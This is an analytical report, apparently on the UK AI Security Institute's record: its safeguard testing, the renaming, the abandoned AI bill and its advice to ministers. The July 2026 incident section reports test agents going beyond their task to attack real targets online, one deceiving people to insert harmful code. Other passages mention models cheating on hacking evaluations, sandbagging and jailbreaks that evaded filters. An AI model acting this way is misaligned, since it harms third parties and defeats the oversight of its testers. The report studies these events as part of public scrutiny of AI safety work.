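Companies have fixed many of the weaknesses the institute reported, including, according to Narayan, dozens each at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a new type of jailbreak that hid harmful conversations from its filters, and that it had restructured its safeguards as a result.

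OpenAI described a similar process for GPT-6 Astra, in which its own staff and outsiders tested the model for jailbreaks and the company then made fixes. It also retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which can show whether a later change has undone an earlier fix.

The number of repairs is only a rough measure of safety. If testers report 30 jailbreaks and a company blocks all of them, the model is harder to misuse, but nobody knows whether five or 500 more remain. A high number of repairs could mean that the testers are skilled or that the safeguards were poor to begin with.

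It is harder to find a case where the institute's findings changed a release date. No company appears to have said publicly that it delayed a model because of them. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 although the institute had found ways round their safeguards. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" and was relying on safeguards to make the release acceptable, so it may have largely expected the result.

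A company might still delay a launch to fix a problem, and would have little reason to announce it. But judging by the public evidence, the institute has influenced how companies protect their models more than whether they release them.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. Some of the AI agents had gone beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get harmful code into a publicly used software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute found no resulting harm in the real world.

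The testers ran the same challenge 122 times in total across seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of them belonged to a single line of activity.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the companies' cyber safeguards and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going beyond the task. But agents sometimes behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed. The institute could not tell how far they understood that their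 targets were real.

The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and gone unnoticed for up to three days. The institute had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran, and general security monitoring eventually caught the behaviour. The institute admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

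The AI Security Institute had also had some warning. A week before the alert, it reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Earlier in July it had described using frontier models to search a copy of its own research platform for security flaws. Its staff found and fixed several, including one that could have let an attacker impersonate other users. Those fixes made the platform harder to break into, but the trouble later that month came from agents going out through a connection that the institute had opened on purpose.

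Country News, an Australian news site, treated the incident as a sign of how lax the safeguards around agent testing were. The criticism was fair, and the institute conceded much of it. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators suspected this incident and similar ones at AI companies were a stunt to show off the power of the companies' products. That is less convincing in the institute's case, because it had no product to sell, the disclosure embarrassed it, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

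The institute promised to make testers justify internet access each time, to monitor tests as they run, and to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also began searching past tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

In late September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks like those in the July incident more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In December 2025 the institute had written that there was no evidence yet of models trying to copy themselves or deliberately underperform without being prompted. The July incident involved different behaviour, but it showed that reassuring findings about what models do unprompted could quickly go out of date.

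### How much can outsiders rely on the results?

A test score can be too high or too low. A model that cheats may get the right answer without the skill that the task is meant to measure, so testers have to read records of what it did. A model may also fail only because it has used up its allowance of tokens, the pieces of text that it reads and writes. In the institute's tests on its earlier ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. Attackers with more money than the testers might therefore get better results from the same model. The institute also found that models could sometimes deliberately do badly when told to. If a model did this without being told, testers might mistake a dangerous system for a harmless one.

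Simulated networks can also overstate or understate the danger of a real attack. They lack defenders who might catch an intruder, but many real companies use old software, neglect repairs and protect their systems less carefully than the builders of Zero Energy did. The range is probably a poor guide to an attack on a bank with a large security team, and it may understate the danger to a small firm or a local council.

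Outsiders also see only part of the evidence, because the institute shares its most detailed findings privately with companies and other parts of government. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is meant to show general trends, not to compare particular models or developers, so readers cannot use it to choose the safer product. Secrecy is easy to defend when a finding would help a criminal, but it also protects companies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it serves.

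The institute was more open about the Zero Energy results. It named the models, gave success rates and costs, disclosed its setup error and published a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But the results came out about two weeks after the model's launch, and the joint reports of 2024 had also come out after launch.

The institute has not published a level of ability at which it would call a model unsafe. For Zero Energy, it compared the results with a threshold OpenAI had written. OpenAI therefore set the standard, rated its own model and decided to release it, and the government's testers confirmed the rating.

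A public threshold could give the results more force. The institute could say, for example, that no company should release a model able to solve Zero Energy unless its safeguards had withstood a set number of hours of expert attack. Ministers and customers would then know when a company had ignored a warning. But models improve so fast that any threshold might soon be out of date, and people could mistake a pass for a guarantee of safety. Companies might also become less willing to share models with an institute that could publicly fail them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

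Even a well-chosen threshold would depend on safeguards that nobody can yet guarantee will work. In November 2026 the institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

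## How did the institute fare after the 2024 election and its 2025 renaming?

After winning the July 2024 election, Labour kept the institute, its chair, its researchers and its arrangements with AI companies, and later gave it more money. But it did not keep its promise to give the institute a basis in law. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and ruled out work on bias and free speech, though most of its research carried on as before.

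### What Labour promised

Labour inherited a policy fairly close to its own. In February 2024 Sunak's government had accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose models would need binding rules in the long term, but it did not commit to a law, according to *UK AI policy developments and where next*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law across Europe, noted that such rules would have applied only to the few organisations building these models.

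Labour proposed firmer measures. Peter Kyle, then its shadow technology secretary, said that same month that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code and legally require AI companies to share their test data. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* also quotes the party's manifesto, which promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Just after the election, Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported that Kyle had also pledged to put the institute on a statutory footing.

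Ministers normally need Parliament's agreement to abolish a body on a statutory footing, because an Act of Parliament establishes it and sets out its powers. The institute lacked this protection because it was only a directorate, one of the teams inside DSIT.

Kyle became Technology Secretary and repeated the pledge within weeks. On 26 July 2024, he told Parliament that legislation would give the institute "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI" (Kyle, 2024, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*). He said the rules would apply to a small number of developers and focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", and that he would begin a consultation "shortly".

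This was still only an intention. In the King's Speech nine days earlier, the government had listed more than 35 bills for the parliamentary session but stopped short of proposing a specific law on AI, as Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported.

In the same July statement, Kyle asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for using AI to raise economic growth. Clifford's plan came out within six months, but the government does not appear to have published the consultation on regulation.

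### What became of the bill

The institute took the promise seriously. Apparently in the autumn of 2024, it advertised for a deputy director to work out what it would need to operate under its own statute. The Civil Service advert, *Talent and Operations Deputy Director (AI Safety Institute)*, described this as "very akin to standing up a new organisation from scratch". A directorate can use its department's payroll, lawyers and offices, whereas a separate body may need its own. The institute was still building its staff, and the same person would also have to recruit researchers and set up the San Francisco office.

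At a Financial Times conference on 6 November, Kyle said the voluntary agreement on testing was working and called it "a good code". But he said the bill would make such agreements with the leading developers legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. According to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which reposted the newspaper's report, he said this would give the institute "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Tech Monitor reported that he planned to legislate in 2025.

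Independence could have mattered if, for example, the institute had found a serious flaw in a model whose developer was about to announce a large investment in Britain. The staff of a directorate work for the minister, who would want the investment. The leaders of an arm's-length body could decide for themselves whether to publish the finding, and the minister would find it harder to overrule them.

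But the bill was already becoming more modest. In December, Kyle told MPs that making the voluntary framework law would not impose stricter safety-testing conditions on developers, and that he would keep the legislation broad to avoid "over-regulation" (Hersey, 2024, *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*). The Tony Blair Institute understood that DSIT wanted the bill only to make the companies' existing commitments binding and to move the AI Safety Institute to arm's length from government. Even this would have changed a good deal, because a company that had promised to allow testing could no longer have backed out without breaking the law.

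Ministers kept promising the bill for a few more months. One told the House of Lords on 21 November that the bill would strengthen the institute and build on the commitments companies had made at the Bletchley summit and later in Seoul (Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)). The government also agreed with the Commons science committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and again said it would consult shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

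The promise then faded, though no one formally withdrew it. When Kyle explained the institute's new name to Parliament on 24 February 2025, he mentioned neither the bill nor a statutory footing. The same day, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with President Trump's administration. In June it reported that ministers now wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

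By July 2025 ministers were pointing to existing regulators when asked directly about powers for the institute. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, said the institute's role was to build an evidence base to inform the government's decisions. In a Lords debate two months later, a peer asked ministers to put limits on dangerous AI systems into "the promised AI Bill", and the responding minister described the government's work with regulators.

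In support of the original plan, the PoliticsHome opinion article *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* contrasted Kyle's pledge to legislate with the July 2025 answer and called for a statutory footing with real regulatory powers. In 2026 another commentator, Ritchie, argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for legislation had grown stronger since the manifesto, because in 2024 Labour was mostly legislating for abilities that AI might have one day, and by 2026 models had many of them. The institute's test results support that argument.

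Narayan joined the Cabinet under Andy Burnham in 2026 and was sceptical about a bill at first. At Labour's autumn conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

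That was a weak reason not to legislate. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed books may have to pay damages to the copyright owners, but that is not a ban on training. The argument also overlooks the purpose of the promised bill. Most frontier developers train their models abroad, and Labour's concern in 2024 was making those models safe for people in Britain.

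The institute's move in July 2026 also went against Kyle's plan to put it at arm's length. When Burnham abolished DSIT, he brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Ruth Anderson, who answered for the government in the Lords, said it would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, although the formal announcement gave responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office. Lord Tarassenko warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. The institute was still publishing major tests that autumn, so the move does not seem to have held it up for long. Ministers could make the move only because they had never given the institute the protection they had promised.

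### A late clause in the cyber bill

The government came closer to legislating in October 2026, through a bill on another subject. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. It would extend those rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

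On 12 October, days after dismissing the idea of a bill for its own sake, Narayan said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would consider using the cyber bill to protect essential services against AI systems that evade human oversight. A week later it proposed an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Ministers would consult industry and set the details later through secondary legislation, the rules they make under powers in an Act.

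The amendment may reach much further than that. Smith (2026) argued in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and punish those that refused. If an electricity company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as one of the company's critical suppliers, and the bill would then apply to the developer too.

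Smith objected that ministers had introduced such a broad power at almost the last stage, when Parliament had little time to examine it. She also feared that regulation would slow the arrival of new models. She cited research by the think tank GovAI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain at least part of its delays.

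It is hard to say how much of Labour's promise the clause would fulfil. If Smith is right, it would give the government some power to test models, but only when their developers supplied essential services, and it does not appear to put the institute on a statutory footing. In November the Commons business committee still listed the lack of a statutory power of access among the gaps in British law.

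The bill had not yet passed by the end of that month. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham promised to pass it, but for frontier AI he proposed international principles rather than a separate British law. Khan responded that "principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).

### What Labour cut and what the institute received

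Labour's largest cut came in August 2024, when it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, saying the previous government had never set the money aside. About £800 million was for a very large supercomputer in Edinburgh. The other £500 million was to expand the AI Research Resource, the network of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol.

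The decision hurt British researchers more than it hurt the institute's staff, who can test closed models on the companies' own computers. Labour went ahead with Isambard-AI, and in June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million in funding.

The cuts appear not to have reduced the institute's own funding. Its spending is hard to follow from year to year, because ministers have usually announced totals without saying which years they cover.

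| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money for the Taskforce |
| February 2024 | £100 million | The institute (probably the same money) |
| 2025 | About £66 million a year | The institute's public funding |
| October 2026 | An extra £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |

Labour seems to have at least matched the Conservatives' promise to hold the institute's annual funding at its 2024–25 level, and the latest increase, of £120 million, is large. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how long the money has to last. If it is spread over three years on top of the existing £66 million a year, the institute would have about £106 million a year, or 60 per cent more than before. If it is for a single year, the budget would almost triple.

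The government was now also spending money on AI risks outside the institute. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats (£100 million of it for a new AI Biosecurity Lab) and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. The institute's share of the funding for these security measures was a little under a third. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats rather than test whether models could help create them, but the two bodies will probably compete for some of the same scientists.

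### The new name

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. Ten days later he gave Parliament his reasons. In his written statement, he said the name better reflected the team's essential remit and "the priorities they have always focussed on". These were serious risks with security implications:

- the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons
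- cyberattacks
- crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse

He linked the change to the government's wider programme, in which national security was a central aim, and argued that Britain could gain the economic benefits of AI only if it dealt with the risks.

Kyle said the institute's work did not centre on "freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He said other parts of DSIT would deal with these, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways of reducing bias in AI systems. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations" of such a body, but he gave no evidence of what the public expected.

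The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had just announced plans to ban possession of AI tools designed for that purpose, and the team would look for ways to stop abusers from using the technology at all. This gave the institute a role in ordinary policing as well as in preventing rare disasters.

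Kyle also named the institute's partners in defence and intelligence. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, would help it assess scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and draw on the NCSC's knowledge of cyber security. In his letter, Kyle described some of this cooperation as already under way, which supports his claim that security was not a new interest.

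He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. Weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful open-weight model. A developer like that has little reason to seek the institute's approval, but the institute can download such a model and test it without the developer's permission.

Despite the new name, Kyle did not limit the institute's work to the misuse of AI by people. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio. The government included this warning in its explanation of the change, which suggests that it still worried about losing control of AI.

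### Critics and defenders

The most obvious objection was to the exclusion of bias. Kyle said that other teams would deal with bias, but a scheme that funds better ways to reduce it cannot replace an expert team with early access to frontier models. In the Taskforce's 2023 tests, a model gave worse career advice to poorer teenagers. If a new model did the same, it was no longer clear who in government would find out before the public. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that ministers still had a plan.

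Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, had led Trail of Bits' cyber research for the Taskforce. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. She argued that such models have security weaknesses of their own, and that an enemy might be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it.

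She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these dangers, but feared superficial checks that gave military systems "a clean chit before they are ready". To prevent this, she wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". The announcement in Munich gave her some grounds for concern, because Kyle presented the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The government was therefore becoming a partner of a company whose models it tested.

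The institute's later record partly addresses this concern. It has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested and has published embarrassing results about leading companies' models, but it was mostly testing commercial models. Any assessment it has made of a military system is likely to be secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the checks that worried Khlaaf are thorough.

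Ian Hogarth defended the new name in the announcement, which ADS Advance reproduced in *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). He said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security" and called the new team and closer ties with the national security community its next stage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company would continue to work closely with the institute, but he was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic signed its agreement that day.

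Hogarth's account is mostly accurate, because the Taskforce had put national security risks first from the start. But it had also tested models for bias, and ministers had not told the institute to leave out social harms before 2025.

### Did the work change?

Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", but in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". The institute's work before and after the announcement shows which description was more accurate.

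| Area | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth |
| Director | Ollie Ilott | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont as interim director from October 2025 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tested from the start | More and harder tests |
| Safeguards | Jailbreak tests on leading models | The same, with automated attacks |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous agents | More tests, and grants for alignment research |
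| Effects on society | Bias tests in 2023, then other research | Research on persuasion, with bias ruled out |
| Crime | No dedicated team | Criminal misuse team with the Home Office |

The institute's work on weapons, hacking and safeguards continued with no visible break. Bias had already become less prominent, since the institute left it out of its first published test results in May 2024. Kyle's announcement ruled out a return to a subject the institute had largely put aside.

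The institute's work on loss of control grew after the renaming, which suggests that ministers had not really replaced safety with security. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to find ways of keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The fund began with more than £15 million from the institute and its partners, and made its first grants, to about 60 projects, early in 2026. Anthropic was one of the partners. Khlaaf objected to this kind of tie, though in this case the company paid for research and not for a test of its own models.

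When peers debated the most advanced AI in January 2026, one quoted the institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the peer also quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, on autonomous systems that might escape human oversight. The intelligence services had also come to treat loss of control as a security problem, so the institute could keep working on it under its new name.

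Some research on society also continued. In December 2025 the journal Science published the institute's large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions. It found that some methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The subject is close to free speech, which Kyle had ruled out as a research topic, but it also concerns national security, because a foreign government could use persuasive chatbots to influence an election. Under the new name, researchers could apparently still study a social effect if it threatened national security, though discrimination by an employer's software would be much harder to justify on those grounds.

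Beaumont's appointment is the best evidence of a more lasting shift. He had been in charge of AI at GCHQ, and MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* treated his arrival as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. A director influences which projects get staff and money, and one from an intelligence agency is likely to be familiar with that agency's concerns. But Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung still led the research, the alignment grants went ahead under him, and he held the post only until the government appointed a permanent director in 2026.

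The AI Security Institute still describes its purpose broadly. On its website in October 2026, it said governments had a critical role in making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and listed alignment and control among its research subjects. Ministers were also using the word "safety" again. In November 2026, Burnham proposed an international agreement on "AI safety" and asked the institute to help with standards for it.

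### Why did ministers change the name?

For most of the institute's researchers, little changed except the name. Ministers made minor changes to its priorities, adding ordinary crime and formally excluding bias. Neither required a new name, because Kyle could have set up a team with the Home Office while it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

American politics probably explains much of the timing. Trump had returned to office less than four weeks before the renaming. At the Paris summit on 11 February, his vice-president, JD Vance, criticised what he saw as excessive worry about AI safety, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. On the day Kyle announced the new name, Vance, speaking in Munich, accused European governments, including Britain's, of restricting free speech. A British institute devoted to weapons and crime was much easier to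 defend in Washington than one that tested American models for "safety" and judged them for bias.

Kyle did not give this as a reason, and he did not mention the Trump administration in his statement or letter. He did tell Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously". No public document shows that American officials asked for the change, so the evidence for a link is the timing and how closely the exclusions matched the administration's complaints. Labour also had its own reasons. Security and crime were among its main themes, and voters could see the point of preventing fraud and child abuse more easily than the point of "AI safety", which is a vague term.

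The Trump administration soon made a similar change, renaming the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The British and American bodies kept working together, and in July 2026 they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. But any goodwill the British institute earned with its new name had limits. Two months later, the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from the institute.

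## How much have the recruits shaped British policy?

The people who built the Taskforce have kept ministers well informed about frontier AI, and several of them now hold senior posts close to the Prime Minister. It is much harder to find a government decision that their advice changed. The best candidate is Andy Burnham's call in November 2026 for international limits on AI, in which he quoted a letter from the institute. But he was also reacting to a cyberattack and to worried AI companies, and he did not promise a law giving the institute power over developers.

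Access to ministers and high rank do not always bring influence over decisions. An expert can brief a minister every week without changing any decisions, and an adviser with a senior title may mostly carry out what others have decided.

### Where the founders went

| Person | Background | Role in 2023 | Role in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | Chair of the Taskforce | Chair of the institute |
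| Ollie Ilott | Career civil servant | Director of the Taskforce | Head of the 2026 AI Taskforce's staff |
| Henry de Zoete | Entrepreneur and government adviser | Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI | Director of the institute |
| Nate Burnikell | Civil servant | Head of Safety in the Taskforce | Chief strategy officer of the institute |
| Jade Leung | Governance work at OpenAI | Joined in October | Vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the 2026 AI Taskforce |

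Leung rose furthest of those who came from an AI company. While Adam Beaumont was interim director, the AI Security Institute described her as both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. As adviser, she had real influence on policy well beyond safety, and used much of it to help Britain get more AI. When she gave up that job, the Cabinet Office said she had supported work on public services, national security and economic growth. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres.

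She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of "personal circumstances", and also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course". She had the most direct access to Downing Street of any of the recruits, and she moved to advising the government part-time two months before the institute sent Burnham its warning.

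De Zoete became the institute's director in August, when Beaumont went back to GCHQ. According to UKTN, De Zoete had played a key role in setting the institute up. He had also founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the American investor Y Combinator's programme in 2018. A Labour government gave the job to a former adviser to a Conservative prime minister, which suggests that ministers saw the institute as a technical body rather than as Sunak's project. Burnikell also joined the institute's leadership in August.

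Only one of the five people in the table came from a frontier AI company, and Leung's work there was on governance. Geoffrey Irving, the most senior technical recruit, had left by then. The careers are good evidence that the group around the Taskforce prospered in government, but weaker evidence that AI researchers did. Senior posts in Whitehall mostly go to people who know how to get other departments to act. The researchers probably influenced policy through colleagues like Ilott, who could turn a test result into a paper for ministers.

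### The 2026 AI Taskforce

The government created the 2026 AI Taskforce in July, when it abolished DSIT. The unit is part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Patrick Vallance chairs it. In August, Civil Service World reported that Ilott would lead it as a director general, one rank above a director.

The arrangement looks much like the one in 2023, with a well-known figure from outside the civil service as chair and Ilott running the staff. The government has said little publicly about what the new unit can decide. Leung's title, "Security Advisor", suggests that security is only part of the unit's work, while the institute concentrates on research and testing models. It is also unclear whether de Zoete reports to Ilott, who used to have his job.

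The personal links help the institute's findings reach the Prime Minister quickly. They may also help with a problem Neil Lawrence raised in 2023, when he warned the Lords that a central team of experts struggles to spread what it knows. A unit in the Prime Minister's office can press departments to act in a way that a research body cannot. In November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair himself. It may matter more than either of the other two bodies, because Cabinet committees can make decisions that bind the whole government.

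### What the institute tells ministers

One of the institute's stated tasks is to inform policymakers in Britain and allied governments. A government document, the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, promised that the institute's findings would "inform policy decisions" and said they already fed into daily dealings with companies and national security partners. These statements don't show what ministers do with the findings.

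Ministers cite the institute's work in Parliament. When MPs asked about the government's agreements with developers, Narayan cited the number of weaknesses that companies had fixed, and another minister pointed to the institute's early access when peers asked about Anthropic's newest models. In September 2026 the institute's work became a matter for party leaders, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Burnham about this in the Commons, and that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security".

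By then the Prime Minister had to answer for even a single missed test. In 2023 the government had no testing team, so nobody could complain that it had been excluded.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The clearest example of the institute's advice reaching the prime minister is a letter dated Sunday 29 November. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before. On Monday he quoted from the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and Downing Street published all four pages that afternoon.

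In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told Burnham that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go. One possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

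Their main conclusion was that, if nothing changed, AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. They said they believed this but were "highly uncertain", and they warned that the consequences could be seriously harmful. They also warned about the limits of current safety techniques.

The warning became a little stronger as people repeated it. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributed to the institute the view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript published by Byrne, those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the letter. His office then announced that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The officials' uncertainty was still in the letter, but it was no longer the main message.

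Burnham proposed four principles as the start of an international conversation:

- People must be able to control AI at every level, and to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

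The Prime Minister's Office also gave the institute new work. The institute would publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and make its expertise available to other countries. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but did not require them to accept it.

The rest of the government's response that week was mostly about hacking. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks. The international safeguards are meant to be in place before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, though Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act.

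### Did the letter change his mind?

The letter probably did not lead to the four principles and the Cabinet committee by itself, because it arrived only a day before the hearing, which left very little time to design them. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, and on 22 September he told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The Budget had already put £500 million into testing frontier AI and into cyber defence. De Zoete and Burnikell were more likely writing down, in a form the government could publish, advice that they or their colleagues had already given.

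Pressure for similar changes also came from elsewhere. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Twelve days before the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed independent verification and compulsory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's rules. Its chairman, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that his principles echoed the committee's report.

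Burnham said his intervention had come from the institute, the AI companies and conversations with other leaders, and he praised Sunak for creating "a global asset". A politician making an alarming argument has an obvious reason to quote experts, so this praise is weaker evidence of the institute's influence than it might be. Still, he didn't need to name the institute, and the passages he chose dealt with a technical question on which few others in government could have advised him. The institute seems to have affected when he spoke and what he said about the risk more than whether he would act.

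### Which decisions can be traced to its advice?

Other cases make the pattern easier to see.

| Case | The unit's contribution | What followed | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute becomes permanent, October 2023 | Early research and demonstrations | Sunak announced it before the summit | Weak |
| Labour's AI bill, 2024–25 | Preparations to operate under its own statute | The government never introduced the bill | None |
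| Companies' safeguards, 2024–26 | Reports of jailbreaks | OpenAI and Anthropic fixed dozens of weaknesses | Strong |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Ways round both models' safeguards | Anthropic released them anyway | None on release |
| Burnham's four principles, November 2026 | Advice and the published letter | International proposals, no British law | Partial |
| NCSC warning, December 2026 | Results from the Zero Energy range | Public advice on the same day | Strong |

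The links are strongest where a company or another technical body could act on a finding straight away, and weakest where ministers would have had to pass a law or overrule a company. An engineer who receives a jailbreak report can fix the fault that week, but a minister warned that voluntary testing may not be enough must also consider investment, relations with Washington and parliamentary time.

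Some of the largest changes happened before the recruits could have had much effect. Viscount Camrose, a minister in Sunak's government, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that the emphasis had moved towards safety after the white paper of March 2023. He said its tone had perhaps stressed innovation at safety's expense, and that much of the government's effort since then had gone into the Taskforce, the institute and the summit. Sunak had made that shift before the unit recruited its research team, so the researchers gave substance to a policy he had already adopted.

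This evidence is limited to what the government has chosen to reveal. Civil servants normally advise ministers in private, and good advice often stops a bad idea from becoming policy. If the institute had talked a minister out of an unworkable testing rule in 2025, there would be no announcement. The published cases therefore probably understate the institute's influence, though nobody outside government can tell by how much.

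### Best practice instead of rules

Seven weeks before the letter, on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute set out what it wanted from developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing a model. The timing matters because the institute has mostly tested finished models shortly before release, and a company may use a powerful system internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

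The institute described the technical practices and controls it thought most urgent, and offered to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

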